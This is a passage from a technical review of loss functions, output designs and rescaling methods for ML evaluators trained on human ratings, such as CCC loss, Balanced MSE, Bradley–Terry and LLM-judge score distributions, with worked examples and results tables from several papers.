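Pandit and Schuller prove that, for a given mean squared error, the CCC is highest when the scores exaggerate every rating's distance from the mean and lowest when they understate it. Suppose the ratings have an SD of 1 and the mean squared error is 0.25. An evaluator that places every clip 1.5 times as far from the mean as listeners did has a CCC of 0.92, while one that places every clip half as far from the mean has a CCC of 0.80. Choosing by CCC therefore favors the exaggerated scores, even though both sets of scores are equally far from the ratings on average.

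The CCC loss also depends on which clips are batched together, because networks train on small batches and the loss is computed from each batch's mean, SD and covariance. Mitra, Romana and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Speech Emotion with Label Variance and Analyzing Performance Across Speakers*, used batches of 32. In the running example, the ratings in a batch of that size would usually have an SD between 0.75 and 1.25, and the correlation would usually be between about 0.3 and 0.8. The penalty for the same score of 4 therefore varies from batch to batch. If all the clips in a batch have the same rating, the covariance is zero whatever the scores are, and the model learns nothing from that batch.

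The input also made a large difference in Mitra and colleagues' experiments. With the same loss and the same type of network, CCC for valence (how pleasant an emotion is) was 0.34 with basic features of sound and pitch as input, and 0.71 with input from Whisper, a large speech-recognition model. They did not compare the CCC loss with squared error.

Environmental scientists have a measure of their own, Willmott's index of agreement. As a loss it is

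sum of (score − rating)² / sum of (|score − mean rating| + |rating − mean rating|)²

The denominator grows as scores move away from the mean, so the loss favours widely spread scores. For bell-shaped distributions, the loss is 0.47 for the halved evaluator, 0.28 for the original and 0.23 for the one stretched to the SD of the ratings. *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2025) proves that the best constant answer under this loss is one SD above or below the mean. A model that has learned nothing should therefore give every clip a 4, or every clip a 2, for a loss of 0.56. Giving every clip a 3 has a loss of 1, the worst possible. Random numbers with the same mean and SD as the ratings do better than that, with a loss of 0.61.

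This makes the loss hard to recommend for an evaluator that may have little information about some kinds of items. Tyralis and Papacharalampous also find that, as the correlation approaches 1, models trained on this index become the same as those trained on squared error. They tested the index on simulated data and models of river flow, and human ratings may behave differently.

### Correlation losses

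A developer can also train on 1 − correlation. The three versions of the running example's evaluator all have a loss of 0.4, so this loss does not determine how widely the scores spread or where they centre. After training, the scores may range from 0.02 to 0.05 or from −300 to 700. Someone who needs scores on a scale from 1 to 5 has to convert them afterwards.

To keep the scores on the scale, many developers add the two losses together:

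loss = mean squared error + λ × (1 − correlation)

where λ sets the weight of the correlation. The extra term doesn't widen the scores directly. For any given correlation, the best spread under the combined loss is the same as under squared error alone. The scores widen only if the correlation improves.

Yan and colleagues studied why adding a correlation term to squared error often fails to improve the correlation. In their experiments with networks that use attention to combine the parts of an item, such as the frames of a video, the correlation stopped rising early while the squared error kept falling. They trace this to the gradients, which determine how strongly each part of the loss changes the network. The gradient of the correlation is inversely proportional to the SD of the scores, so the correlation term loses influence as the scores spread apart, which they usually do during training.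 For a correlation of 0.6, ratings with an SD of 1 and a weight of λ = 1 on the correlation term, their formulas give the correlation a gradient about 4.2 times as strong as that of squared error when the scores have an SD of 0.1, but only 0.8 times as strong at an SD of 0.6.

One of their remedies is to rescale the correlation term so that this factor cancels. They report higher correlations with no increase in squared error, but they also changed how the network combines the parts of an item, so rescaling may account for only part of the improvement. Correlation can also stay flat while squared error falls because the network has already found the best order its data allows and is still spreading out its scores. To tell whether a flat curve is a problem, a developer can raise λ and see whether the correlation on new items improves.

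### Losses for uneven ratings

When most ratings lie in the middle, the simplest way to give the extremes more influence is to weight each item by the inverse of its rating's frequency, as Kitamoto and colleagues did with typhoons. With few items per rating, the weights become erratic, because one rating may by chance occur twice and its neighbour ten times. Label distribution smoothing evens out the counts across neighbouring ratings before computing the weights.

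Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression*, start from a different assumption about use. They want a model that does well on a test set in which every rating is equally common. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a rating given a clip is proportional to two things multiplied together: how likely such a clip is among clips with that rating, and how common the rating is. Only the second changes between the training set and the even test set. So Ren and colleagues let the network predict as if all ratings were equally common. During training they multiply its predicted probabilities by the actual frequencies, rescale them to sum to 1, and compare the result with the data. In use they skip this step. The loss works out as

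(rating − score)² / 2σ² + log(average of exp(−(r − score)² / 2σ²) over all training ratings r)

where σ is the SD of the prediction error, which the network can learn. The first part is ordinary squared error. The second is large when the score lies among common ratings, so it pushes scores out of the crowded middle. If all ratings are equally common, it is constant and only squared error remains.

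Suppose three quarters of the training clips have a rating of 3 and the rest a 5, and the model cannot tell them apart. Training with squared error pushes the model towards a score of 3.5 for every clip, while Balanced MSE pushes it towards 4 because it treats the two ratings as equally likely. If the clips the model is used on have the same mix as the training clips, using Balanced MSE raises the mean squared error from 0.75 to 1.

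In the running example, Balanced MSE would multiply each score's distance from the mean by 1/0.36, or about 2.8. The table compares the scores that models trained with three different losses would give from the same information, before clipping to the rating scale.

| | Squared error | CCC loss | Balanced MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD of scores | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Average score of clips rated 5 | 3.72 | 4.20 | 5.00 |
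| Average rating of clips scored 4 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 3.36 |
| CCC | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Mean squared error | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.78 |

Clips rated 5 now get a score of 5 on average, which is what many developers want when they complain about compression. But most clips that get a score of 5 have lower ratings, because excellent clips are rare. The squared error is also well above the 1.00 that a model would get by always predicting 3. A developer can reduce the stretch, which is 1 + σ² / (variance of the ratings), by fixing σ at a lower value. Using a σ of 0.8 instead of the fitted 1.33 would give the scores an SD of about 1.0.

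Ren and colleagues tested the loss on estimating people's ages from photographs, few of which show children or old people. The table gives the average error in years. In its last column, every age band counts equally.

| Training | All photos | Common ages | Rare ages | Equal weight per band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.06 | 7.23 | 26.33 | 13.92 |
| Reweighted | 7.81 | 7.07 | 25.13 | 13.12 |
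| Reweighted and smoothed | 7.79 | 7.08 | 24.64 | 13.09 |
| Balanced MSE | 8.12 | 7.58 | 23.05 | 12.66 |

Compared with ordinary training, Balanced MSE reduced the error on rare ages by 3.3 years, increased it by 0.35 years on common ones, and left the overall average about the same. The error on rare ages was still 23 years, so the network remained poor at estimating how old these people were. Reweighting reduced the error on rare ages by less but did not increase it on common ones. For typhoons, however, reweighting clearly increased the overall error.

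Ren and colleagues argue that reweighting is inherently weaker than Balanced MSE. On simulated data, reweighting was further from the true relationship, even with the exact frequencies, and its results varied a lot between random samples. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, however, the two methods lead to the same scores, since both give the average rating a clip would have if all ratings were equally common. Reweighting is weaker because it relies on a few rare items with very large weights. For example, the judge's scores for terrible counselling sessions would depend almost entirely on the two sessions rated 1.

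These losses make sense if the evaluator will score items with a more even mix of quality than its training set had, or if errors on rare items matter more. If extremes are as rare in use as in training, a developer who wants to catch more of them can keep squared error and move the cut-off, which leaves the scores usable for everything else.

### Ranking and preference losses

People can also compare two items and say which is better. The usual way to train on such preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a score and assumes that

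probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. It is smallest when the gap between two scores equals log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of raters who prefer A. That gap is 0.41 if 60% prefer A and 2.20 if 90% do. The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it.

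Disagreement between raters therefore narrows these scores. Suppose two clips differ in true quality by one point, and listeners compare them by rating each in their head, with the error SD of 1.2 from the running example. About 72% of listeners will prefer the better clip, which corresponds to a gap of 0.95 between the scores. If the listeners' errors were half as large, 88% would prefer it, and the gap would be 2.0. With squared error, rater noise averages out and doesn't narrow the scores. The narrowing is harmless if raters disagree equally about everything, because multiplying the scores by a constant undoes it, but no single constant works if they disagree more about some kinds of items, such as jokes compared with factual answers.

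Replacing raters' votes with the majority's choice spreads scores out. A 60% preference and a 90% preference are both treated as 100%, so the model can keep reducing its loss by moving the scores of the two items in a pair further apart. Only regularisation, early stopping or contradictory pairs limit the spread.

Speech researchers often derive preferences from ratings and combine losses on both. *Universal Preference-Score-based Pairwise Speech Quality Assessment* (2025) combines a loss on the ratings with a loss on which clip in each pair is rated higher. When its model is trained on preferences alone, the scores still order the clips but no longer lie on the rating scale. *APG-MOS* (2025) adds a logistic ranking loss to absolute error and treats two clips as nearly tied if their ratings differ by less than about 0.1.

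The aim is to separate clips of similar quality, where evaluators do worst. In *From Scores to Preferences* (2025), even the best speech reward model misordered at least 40% of the pairs with the smallest rating differences, which the paper calls a critical bottleneck for such models. Much of this error may be due to noise in the ratings. In the running example, if two clips' four-rater averages differ by 0.25, the smallest possible difference, the higher-rated clip is truly better only about 59% of the time, so even an evaluator that knew every clip's true quality would appear to be wrong on about 41% of such pairs. A ranking loss that trains the model to reproduce the rated order of these pairs mostly teaches it noise, and a threshold of 0.1 would not exclude them. It is safer to give each pair a weight that grows with the difference in ratings.

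### Preferences for order, ratings for scale

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings and pairwise comparisons from the same people. Fifteen experts in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on composition, colour and three other qualities. After a two-day break they compared pairs of the same paintings.

The experts used the rating scale very differently. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons avoid this problem. All five experts made the same choice on 42% of pairs when they compared them directly, but on only 29% when Zhao and colleagues converted their ratings into comparisons of the same pairs.

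Comparing took about 108 hours of the experts' time, and rating took only 7. A ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. A ranking from three experts' ratings correlated 0.91 with the full panel's. At the average speeds, one expert's comparisons took about seven hours, while three experts' ratings took under an hour and a half. By this measure, ratings gave a stable order in much less time.

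Zhao and colleagues then combined the ratings with the comparisons. For each genre and quality, they chose as anchors up to six paintings that the experts had rated 2, 3 or 4 with close agreement. They estimated a score for every painting from the comparisons using Elo, the system that ranks chess players, while pulling the anchors' scores toward their ratings. They then converted the scores to the 1-to-5 scale with an S-shaped curve fitted to the anchors. As a check, they repeated this with a version of Bradley–Terry that allows ties. The two sets of scores differed by 0.16 points on average, compared with 0.28 without anchors. The order of the paintings was almost identical with or without anchors, so the anchors mainly affected the scale.

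Zhao and colleagues also trained a model to score paintings without any human labels. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes images and text, compared 50 paintings with one another and then each of about 3,000 others with ten of those 50. They turned the outcomes into scores and trained the same model to reproduce their order. As baselines, they trained it on its own direct ratings and on its majority votes over repeated comparisons. The last column of the table, calculated from the published averages, gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) that would remain after shifting each model's scores so that their mean matches the experts' mean of 2.95.

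| Training labels | Rank correlation | Average score | RMSE | RMSE without offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.504 | 4.48 | 1.79 | 0.93 |
| Own ratings | 0.557 | 4.25 | 1.61 | 0.95 |
| Majority votes | 0.628 | 4.27 | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| Scores from comparisons | 0.709 | 2.84 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Training on majority votes improved the order but left the scores in a narrow band near the top of the scale, close to the original model's scores, as expected from a loss that depends only on order. Training on scores from comparisons gave a clearly better order than majority votes did. About three fifths of that gain came from giving less weight to pairs with similar scores. The correlation was 0.660 without this weighting.

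Zhao and colleagues also present the lower error as evidence of better calibration. The improvement comes entirely from the offset, which a developer could remove from the other models by subtracting a constant. With the offset removed, the best-ordered scores are slightly further from the experts' scores than the other models' scores are. The best-ordered scores also span roughly the same range as the experts' scores, which is probably too wide for a model of that accuracy.

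No human anchors fixed the range of the training scores. The conversion gives the lowest-ranked painting a 1.19 and the highest a 4.81, regardless of their quality. It is also unclear how the model learned the new scale, because the main part of its reward uses the converted scores only to decide which painting in a pair should rank higher and how much the pair counts. An additional term for the range of the scores may explain it.

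### Four losses on the same audio

*MMMOS* (Lin, Chen and Lee, 2025) compares four losses for training an evaluator of speech, music and sound effects. The first is the CCC loss. The second, a contrastive loss, compares the difference between two scores with the difference between their ratings and ignores small discrepancies. The third, the dual-criterion loss, penalises errors in both the difference between two scores and their order. The fourth adds half the contrastive loss to a squared error that also ignores small errors.

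A loss on the differences between scores constrains their spread but not their mean. If the developer squares the discrepancies between the predicted differences and those in the human ratings, the best spread is the same as under ordinary squared error, so this loss also narrows the scores.

The table compares averaging the features over time with running them through a recurrent network before averaging. The results are for the contest's test set, averaged over each system that generated audio.

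| Loss | Squared error, simple | Correlation, simple | Squared error, recurrent | Correlation, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 1.15 | 0.938 | 1.31 | 0.937 |
| Contrastive | 1.58 | 0.939 | 0.67 | 0.938 |
| Dual-criterion | 1.47 | 0.944 | 0.72 | 0.947 |
| Squared error and contrastive | 1.11 | 0.940 | 1.40 | 0.925 |

The correlations are almost the same throughout, while the squared error varies by more than a factor of two. The losses therefore mainly changed the mean or spread of the scores, not how informative they were about quality. No loss consistently gave the best scale. The contrastive loss had the largest squared error with the simple average and the smallest with the recurrent network.

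Lin and colleagues conclude that the contrastive and dual-criterion losses generalise better to new audio than the combined loss. These two losses gave higher rank correlations in three of the four set-ups, but by at most 0.022, and lower ones in the fourth. The paper does not report the SD of the scores. The SD ratio, together with the correlation, would have shown how much of the squared error came from offset and how much from spread.

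### From intended use to loss

| Intended use | Loss | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Users take each score at face value | Squared error | Calibration slope close to 1 on new items |
| A few wild ratings should not sway the score | Absolute error | That the scores have not collapsed onto the most common rating |
| Ranking items, or picking the best of several | Squared error for ratings, Bradley–Terry for preferences | Accuracy on pairs that raters clearly tell apart |
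| Ranking, with correlation as the official measure | Squared error plus a correlation term | Whether the term improves the correlation on new items |
| Scores must be interchangeable with human ratings | CCC loss with large batches, or squared error and a stretch afterwards | Whether the CCC loss beats the stretched baseline |
| Items in use have a more even mix of quality than the training set | Balanced MSE, or mild reweighting | Error on common items, and scores that fall outside the scale |
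| Catching rare items, with the same mix in use | Squared error and a lower cut-off for good items, or a higher one for bad items | How many ordinary items the new cut-off lets in |
| Many preferences, few ratings | Bradley–Terry, with some well-agreed ratings as anchors | Whether the scale still fits items that were not anchors |

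## Choosing the output layer and architecture

The output layer is the last step of the network, and it produces the score that the network is trained to produce under the loss function. It may give a single number, a probability for each possible rating, or a written answer. Some of these designs rank items more accurately, while others only change how widely the scores spread or how quickly the network trains.

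### One number through a sigmoid

The simplest design turns the network's raw output x, which can be any number, into a score within the rating range. Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, do this in OmniScore, a family of small models that rate answers, translations and summaries for informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. Each score is

score = 1 + 4 × σ(x), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

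The sigmoid function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, so the score always lies between 1 and 5. OmniScore learns by minimising squared error.

The S shape is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. When x changes slightly, the score changes by that amount times

slope = (score − 1) × (5 − score) / 4

The gradient, which determines how strongly training pushes x, is twice the error times this slope. The table shows the gradient's size for a clip rated 5, with and without the sigmoid.

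| Current score | Slope | Gradient with sigmoid | Gradient without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 4.0 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 4.9 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

With a sigmoid output scaled to 1–5 and squared-error loss, the gradient shrinks much faster than the error as the score approaches 5. The sigmoid's input, x, must also move further from zero. It has to reach 1.1 for a score of 4 and 3.7 for a score of 4.9, and no finite x gives a 5. If training stops early, the highest and lowest scores will be the furthest from where they should be. Large mistakes are also slow to correct because the sigmoid is flat at both ends. A clip rated 5 that currently scores 1.1 gets a gradient of only 0.76, less than a fifth of what it would get at a score of 3.

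With a sigmoid, the best score for an item is still its expected rating. The sigmoid can't change the order of the items, because a higher x always gives a higher score. In the running example, few scores come near the ends of the scale and the slope averages 0.91, so the sigmoid would do little harm. It matters more when ratings cluster near one end of the scale, as in OmniScore's training labels, which average 4.14.

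A developer can keep the sigmoid and avoid the weak gradients by switching to a cross-entropy loss. The developer converts each rating to a fraction t = (rating − 1) / 4 and trains the model to minimise −t log σ(x) − (1 − t) log(1 − σ(x)). The gradient with respect to x is then σ(x) − t, which is proportional to the error everywhere on the scale, and the score that minimises the expected loss is still the expected rating.

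OmniScore's published results don't show whether its scores are compressed, because the tables report errors but not correlations or spread. GPT-4.1 supplied the training labels, and people rated only the 8,617 test items. The best version had a mean absolute error of 0.78 and came within one point of the human average on 74% of items. A model that always answered 4 would probably come within one point far more often, because human ratings of 1 and 2 were rare except for paraphrases, which make up 6% of the test.

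Much of the error may come from an offset between the training and test labels. The best version's error was largest on summaries, at 1.09. For informativeness, GPT-4.1 gave the training summaries an average of 1.62, while people gave the test summaries an average of 4.24. Averaged over the four qualities, the gap between the two sets of labels is 1.00 point. An evaluator that reproduced GPT-4.1's averages would have an error at least that large with any output layer, however well it ordered the summaries.

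### A probability for each rating

Instead of a single number, a network can output a probability for each rating. Its score is then usually the mean, which is each rating multiplied by its probability, added up. Here are two invented predictions:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% | 3.0 | 0.45 |
| Clip B | 40% | 5% | 10% | 5% | 40% | 3.0 | 1.82 |

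If the evaluator reports only the mean, both clips get a 3, although four in ten listeners would give clip B a 5 and hardly anyone would give clip A a 5. Reporting the mean narrows the scores exactly as squared error does. In the running example, the predicted distribution would still include the 0.64 of the ratings' variance that the scores miss, but anyone shown only the mean would not see it.

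The distribution gives the probability that a clip's average rating will pass a threshold, which can't be calculated from the mean alone. For example, a clip that scores 3.75 has about a 38% chance of getting an average rating above 4 from four listeners. A company that wants to release clips with at least a one-in-three chance of passing that threshold can use the probability directly.

But evaluators of this kind usually predict individual ratings, so their distributions mix two kinds of uncertainty. In the running example, individual ratings of a clip would vary around the evaluator's score with a variance of 1.72, of which 1.44 comes from disagreement among listeners and only 0.28 from uncertainty about the clip's true quality. The predicted distribution can therefore be wide even when the evaluator estimates true quality quite precisely.

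NIMA (Talebi and Milanfar, 2018), an early and influential design of this kind, predicts what share of people would give a photograph each rating from 1 to 10. Its loss, the earth mover's distance, compares the predicted and actual cumulative shares, meaning the share of ratings at or below each level. Suppose everyone gave a photograph a 5. If the network puts all its probability on 4, the cumulative shares differ at one level, and if it puts all of it on 1, they differ at four. Ordinary cross-entropy over separate categories penalizes the two mistakes equally, because it depends only on the probability given to the correct rating.

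NIMA needs the full set of ratings for each photograph, but many datasets publish only their mean and variance. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Regress Accurate Image Quality Scores*, You, Cai and colleagues (2025) reconstruct an approximate distribution from those two numbers. Their evaluator, DeQA-Score, is a language model that completes a sentence about an image's quality with "bad", "poor", "fair", "good" or "excellent". To make a training label, they draw a bell curve with the mean and variance of the human ratings and measure how much of it falls within half a point of each word's number, from 1 for "bad" to 5 for "excellent". An image with a mean of 3.5 and an SD of 0.6 gets 5% "poor", 45% "fair", 45% "good" and 5% "excellent". Because the curve runs past the ends of the scale, they then adjust the percentages slightly to add up to 100% and reproduce the human mean.

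An earlier method, Q-Align, divided the rating scale into five equal intervals and labeled each image with a single word. An image rated 3.38 was "fair" and one rated 3.49 was "good", and the labels didn't show that the ratings were almost the same. You et al. trained the same base model with each kind of label on three datasets and tested it on eight. The table shows results for four of the eight.

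| Test set | Correlation, single word | Correlation, distribution | Rank correlation, single word | Rank correlation, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KonIQ (ordinary photos) | 0.945 | 0.954 | 0.938 | 0.943 |
| KADID (artificial damage) | 0.935 | 0.951 | 0.934 | 0.947 |
| PIPAL (images restored by software) | 0.409 | 0.472 | 0.420 | 0.472 |
| AGIQA-3K (AI-generated images) | 0.788 | 0.791 | 0.733 | 0.729 |

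Rank correlation rose on six of the eight test sets and fell by 0.004 on the other two, so the distributions improved the order on most of them. The gain can also be mostly in the scale. When You and colleagues trained their complete system on KonIQ alone, its ordinary correlation on KonIQ was 0.953, compared with 0.941 for Q-Align, but the rank correlations were 0.941 and 0.940. Unlike rank correlation, ordinary correlation falls when scores and ratings follow a rising curve instead of a straight line, so these results show that the new labels straightened the scale and barely changed the order.

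The clearest benefit is in the distribution itself. The model trained on single words put nearly all its probability on one word, even for images that people disagreed about. You and colleagues could use their better distributions to calculate how likely people are to prefer one image to another:

probability that A beats B = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

Adding a loss on this probability for pairs from the same dataset lets a model learn from several datasets with different standards. With this loss, the rank correlation on AGIQA-3K rose from 0.729 to 0.745. Adding a word for the raters' disagreement to the training sentence did not consistently improve results.

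Five levels cannot represent strong agreement on a score that falls between two of them. A mean of 3.5 with an SD of 0.25 becomes half "fair" and half "good", which has an SD of 0.5. Such images are rare in KonIQ, and single ratings in the running example vary far too much for this to matter.

### How many levels a language model needs

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting MLLM Based Image Quality Assessment* that choosing among five words causes errors that training cannot remove. They calculate that even if a model always picks Q-Align's correct word, its scores will have a mean squared error of 18/125, or 0.144. For images spread evenly over the scale, the figure should be 2/15, or 0.133. Its square root, 0.365, is close to the 0.366 to 0.389 that You and colleagues measured on three datasets.

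Three fifths of this error comes from how Q-Align numbers its levels, not from having only five of them. The intervals have midpoints of 1.4, 2.2, 3.0, 3.8 and 4.6, but the method scores them as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Using the midpoints would reduce the error from 0.133 to 0.053. The mismatch also stretches the scores. In the running example, the best scores from these five levels would have an SD of about 0.68 instead of 0.60, with a calibration slope of about 0.9.

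The calculation also assumes that the model puts all its probability on the right word. A model that spreads its probability over several words loses much less. In the running example, the model should give "good" a probability of 30% for a clip with an expected rating of 3.2, and 32% for one with an expected rating of 3.3. "Fair" is the most likely word for both clips, but the means of their distributions still differ. Because noise in the ratings blurs the borders between levels, probabilities over five levels can rank clips much more finely than five distinct scores could.

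More levels might still make that order easier to learn. In *ArtiMuse*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rate the beauty of images from 0 to 100. They assigned each whole-number score to a two-letter token from "aa" to "ey" (tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model reads and writes). The final score is again the mean over all the tokens. They compared these tokens with other token sets on AVA, from which they used about 236,000 images, and on their own dataset, ArtiMuse-10K, which has 9,000 training images.

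| Output | Rank correlation, AVA | Rank correlation, ArtiMuse-10K |
|---|---|---|
| 5 quality words | 0.820 | 0.571 |
| 25 existing tokens | 0.823 | 0.006 |
| 50 existing tokens | 0.825 | 0.612 |
| 100 existing tokens, no natural order | 0.826 | 0.582 |
| 100 existing tokens, alphabetical | 0.827 | 0.614 |
| 100 newly added tokens | 0.824 | 0.029 |

The choice of output format hardly matters on AVA, where writing the score as an ordinary number gave 0.820 and using 200 tokens gave 0.823. On the small dataset, going from 5 words to 100 alphabetical tokens improved the ranking noticeably, but two of the designs in the table learned practically nothing. Unstable training is a more likely cause than coarseness, which can't explain why 25 tokens failed when 5 words worked. Cao and colleagues suggest that the versions with new tokens failed to converge. They don't report the SD of the scores, so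 the failed models could have collapsed to the mean or scattered their scores at random. Repeating each run a few times would show how much of the difference between designs is due to chance.

You et al. found that far fewer levels worked best. With numbers as level names, the correlation on KonIQ was 0.945 with 5 levels, 0.949 with 8 and 0.930 with 12. Finer levels leave fewer training examples for each level. ArtiMuse-10K has about 90 training images per token on average, and fewer at the extremes. Cross-entropy also treats a 57 as no closer to 58 than to 0. A label that spreads some probability over neighbouring tokens would let them share examples.

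The names of the levels make only a small difference. You et al. replaced the quality words with "car", "bus", "train", "plane" and "ship", and the correlation on KonIQ was 0.953, against 0.957 for the normal version. Tang et al. invented new tokens with no prior meaning, which raised the correlation from 0.932 to 0.944 and the rank correlation from 0.938 to 0.942.

In their full system, Q-Scorer, the language model outputs one of five new tokens, and a small network trained on squared error maps the model's internal representation of that token to a single number. Compared with taking the mean over the same tokens, this raised the correlation on KonIQ from 0.944 to 0.959 and the rank correlation from 0.942 to 0.948, so the scale improved more than the order. On CSIQ, a set of artificially damaged images that the model had not trained on, the rank correlation rose from 0.717 to 0.732.

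Tang and colleagues also argue that the error of such a network can in theory shrink to zero, because a large enough network can approximate any function. That holds only if the image determines its rating exactly. Otherwise, training with squared error teaches the small network to predict the expected rating, and the scores narrow as usual. In practice, a deeper network, with a correlation of 0.938, did worse than the one they chose.

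### Reading more than the written score

A language model that writes "4" has also assigned probabilities to the other ratings. Suppose it gives one answer a 30% chance of a 3, 60% of a 4 and 10% of a 5, and another answer 10%, 60% and 30%. The most likely rating is 4 for both, but the means are 3.8 and 4.2. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the mean consistently worked better than using the most likely rating, whether the judge scored answers singly, in pairs or in lists. Using the mean often reduces the spread of scores while ranking the answers better. Similarly, the scores in the running example are less spread out but more accurate before rounding.

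The same study found that written reasoning can collapse the distribution, often making the judge less accurate. Once the model has written that an answer is good but leaves out an important point, the probability of a 4 may be close to 100%, and the mean is then no more informative than the written score. Another attempt at the reasoning might have led to a 3, so capturing that uncertainty requires generating the reasoning several times and averaging the scores.

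Training can also take the mean into account. Cross-entropy on the written number penalises a judge equally for putting probability on a 2 or on a 5 when the right score is 1. Regression-aware fine-tuning instead minimises the squared distance between the mean of the judge's distribution and the right score. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) combine this with written reasoning in *TRACT*. They trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, on about 100,000 examples that GPT-4 had written and scored, so it learned from a model's ratings rather than people's. The table gives average correlations with the reference scores of four test sets.

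| Reasoning | Training loss | Score taken from | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-entropy | Written number | 0.488 | 0.483 |
| None | Regression-aware | Mean | 0.623 | 0.605 |
| Model's own | Cross-entropy | Written number | 0.521 | 0.512 |
| Model's own | Cross-entropy | Mean | 0.617 | 0.596 |
| Model's own | Regression-aware | Mean | 0.650 | 0.628 |

The third and fourth rows use the same training and differ only in how the score is obtained from the model's output. Changing this raised the rank correlation by 0.084, and the new loss added another 0.032. Widening the scores by a constant factor could not have produced either gain. Anyone with access to a judge's probabilities can therefore get much of the benefit without retraining, though developers of commercial models don't always provide that access.

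The source of the reasoning used for training made a large difference. Chiang and colleagues first trained the model on reasoning written by GPT-4. On the training examples, its typical error was 0.12 points when it was given GPT-4's reasoning but 0.63 when it had to write its own, because it had learned to infer scores from GPT-4's reasoning. They therefore had this model write new reasoning for every example, paired that reasoning with the original scores, and trained a fresh copy of Mistral on the result. The new model's typical error was 0.45 whether it was given the reasoning or wrote its own. Without this second stage, the average correlation on the test sets was only 0.556.

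Squared error on the mean ignores the shape of the distribution. If the right score is 3, a judge that puts all its probability on 3 and one that splits it evenly between 1 and 5 both have a loss of zero. Chiang and colleagues keep a cross-entropy term, which gives the first judge a lower loss. A developer who drops that term can still use the mean, but shouldn't treat the probabilities as a measure of uncertainty.

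In 2026, *REAL* extended this approach to reinforcement learning. For each item, the judge writes several pieces of reasoning, each followed by a distribution over scores. The reward increases as the distribution's mean gets closer to the right score, with a bonus for putting probability on that score. Training favours reasoning that leads to accurate means and also adjusts the final distribution directly. With Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, the average correlation was 0.084 higher than with supervised training, and the rank correlation 0.072 higher.

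*REAL* also tested the more common reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. When applied to a model already trained with TRACT, this reward gave much poorer correlations, as one would expect, because a judge earns the most exact matches by always giving the most likely rating. A judge that does this perfectly puts all its probability on one rating, so every item whose most likely rating is 4 gets the same score.

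### Combining a language model with a trained network

Large language models may handle tasks that are too difficult for small networks, but their scores are coarser. In *Reasoning-Intensive Regression*, Tchuindjo and Khattab (2025) study tasks where this tradeoff is sharp, because accurate scoring requires careful analysis of a text and there are few training examples. When they fine-tuned NeoBERT, a compact text encoder, its predictions collapsed to the mean and its concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) was 0.01.

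A model with a CCC that low may have learned nothing, or it may have ordered the items usefully but given them nearly identical scores. With a correlation of 0.6 and equal means, the SD ratio would have to be about 0.008 to give a CCC of 0.01. Developers should check the correlation before discarding such a model, since rescaling could make its scores usable if the order is useful.

Tchuindjo and Khattab's remedy, MENTAT, combines a language model with a small trained network. The language model scores a batch of examples, examines its mistakes together and uses them to improve its instructions. It then scores each item several times, and the network combines those scores into one. They report improvements of up to 65% over both plain prompting and the fine-tuned network, but still see plenty of room for better methods.

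Both halves of this design can improve the order. Better instructions may help the model catch things it had missed, and several whole-number scores can make finer distinctions than one. But the combining network can also raise the CCC just by stretching the scores. A developer can check for this, as with the CCC loss, by comparing the network with a stretched average of the repeated scores.

### Estimating the noise-free input

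All the designs so far take the input as given. In December 2025, Ting proposed one that doesn't, as a remedy for the flattening that noisy inputs cause. LatentNN treats the clean value of every training input as an unknown and estimates it together with the network's weights. It minimises

(label − prediction from clean input)² / label noise variance + (measured input − clean input)² / input noise variance

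added up over all the training examples. An ordinary network can explain a point that lies off its curve only as an error in the label. LatentNN can also move the point sideways, at a cost that depends on how noisy the measurement was, so noise in the inputs no longer flattens the curve as much. The method needs to know the size of the noise, and it works best when the noise is less than about half as large as the real variation in the input.

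Ting tested LatentNN on simulated data and the spectra of stars, not on human ratings. The steeper curve is often the wrong choice for a rating evaluator. If an evaluator measures each clip's true quality with an error of 0.7 points, an ordinary fit multiplies each measurement's distance from the mean by 0.56, which gives the running example's SD of 0.6. A perfect correction would replace 0.56 with 1. If the developer feeds equally noisy recordings into the corrected model, its scores have an SD of 1.07 and still correlate 0.75 with true quality, but their mean squared error against true quality rises from 0.28 to 0.50.

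The correction does suit the earlier case of an evaluator that learned from phone recordings and now scores studio ones. With several features, it might also rank the recordings better, because an ordinary fit gives too little weight to features that were noisy in training and no longer are. But the correction requires knowing how noisy each feature is. Astronomers can estimate the error of each measurement from their instruments, but most speech and image evaluators use features extracted by another neural network, which come without error estimates.

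## Rescaling the scores after training

A developer can rescale an evaluator's scores without retraining it, given human ratings for some of the items it has scored. The usual methods keep the items in the same order but differ in what they make the new scores match.

### Four ways to rescale

The first method divides out the calibration error:

new score = mean rating + calibration slope × (score − mean score)

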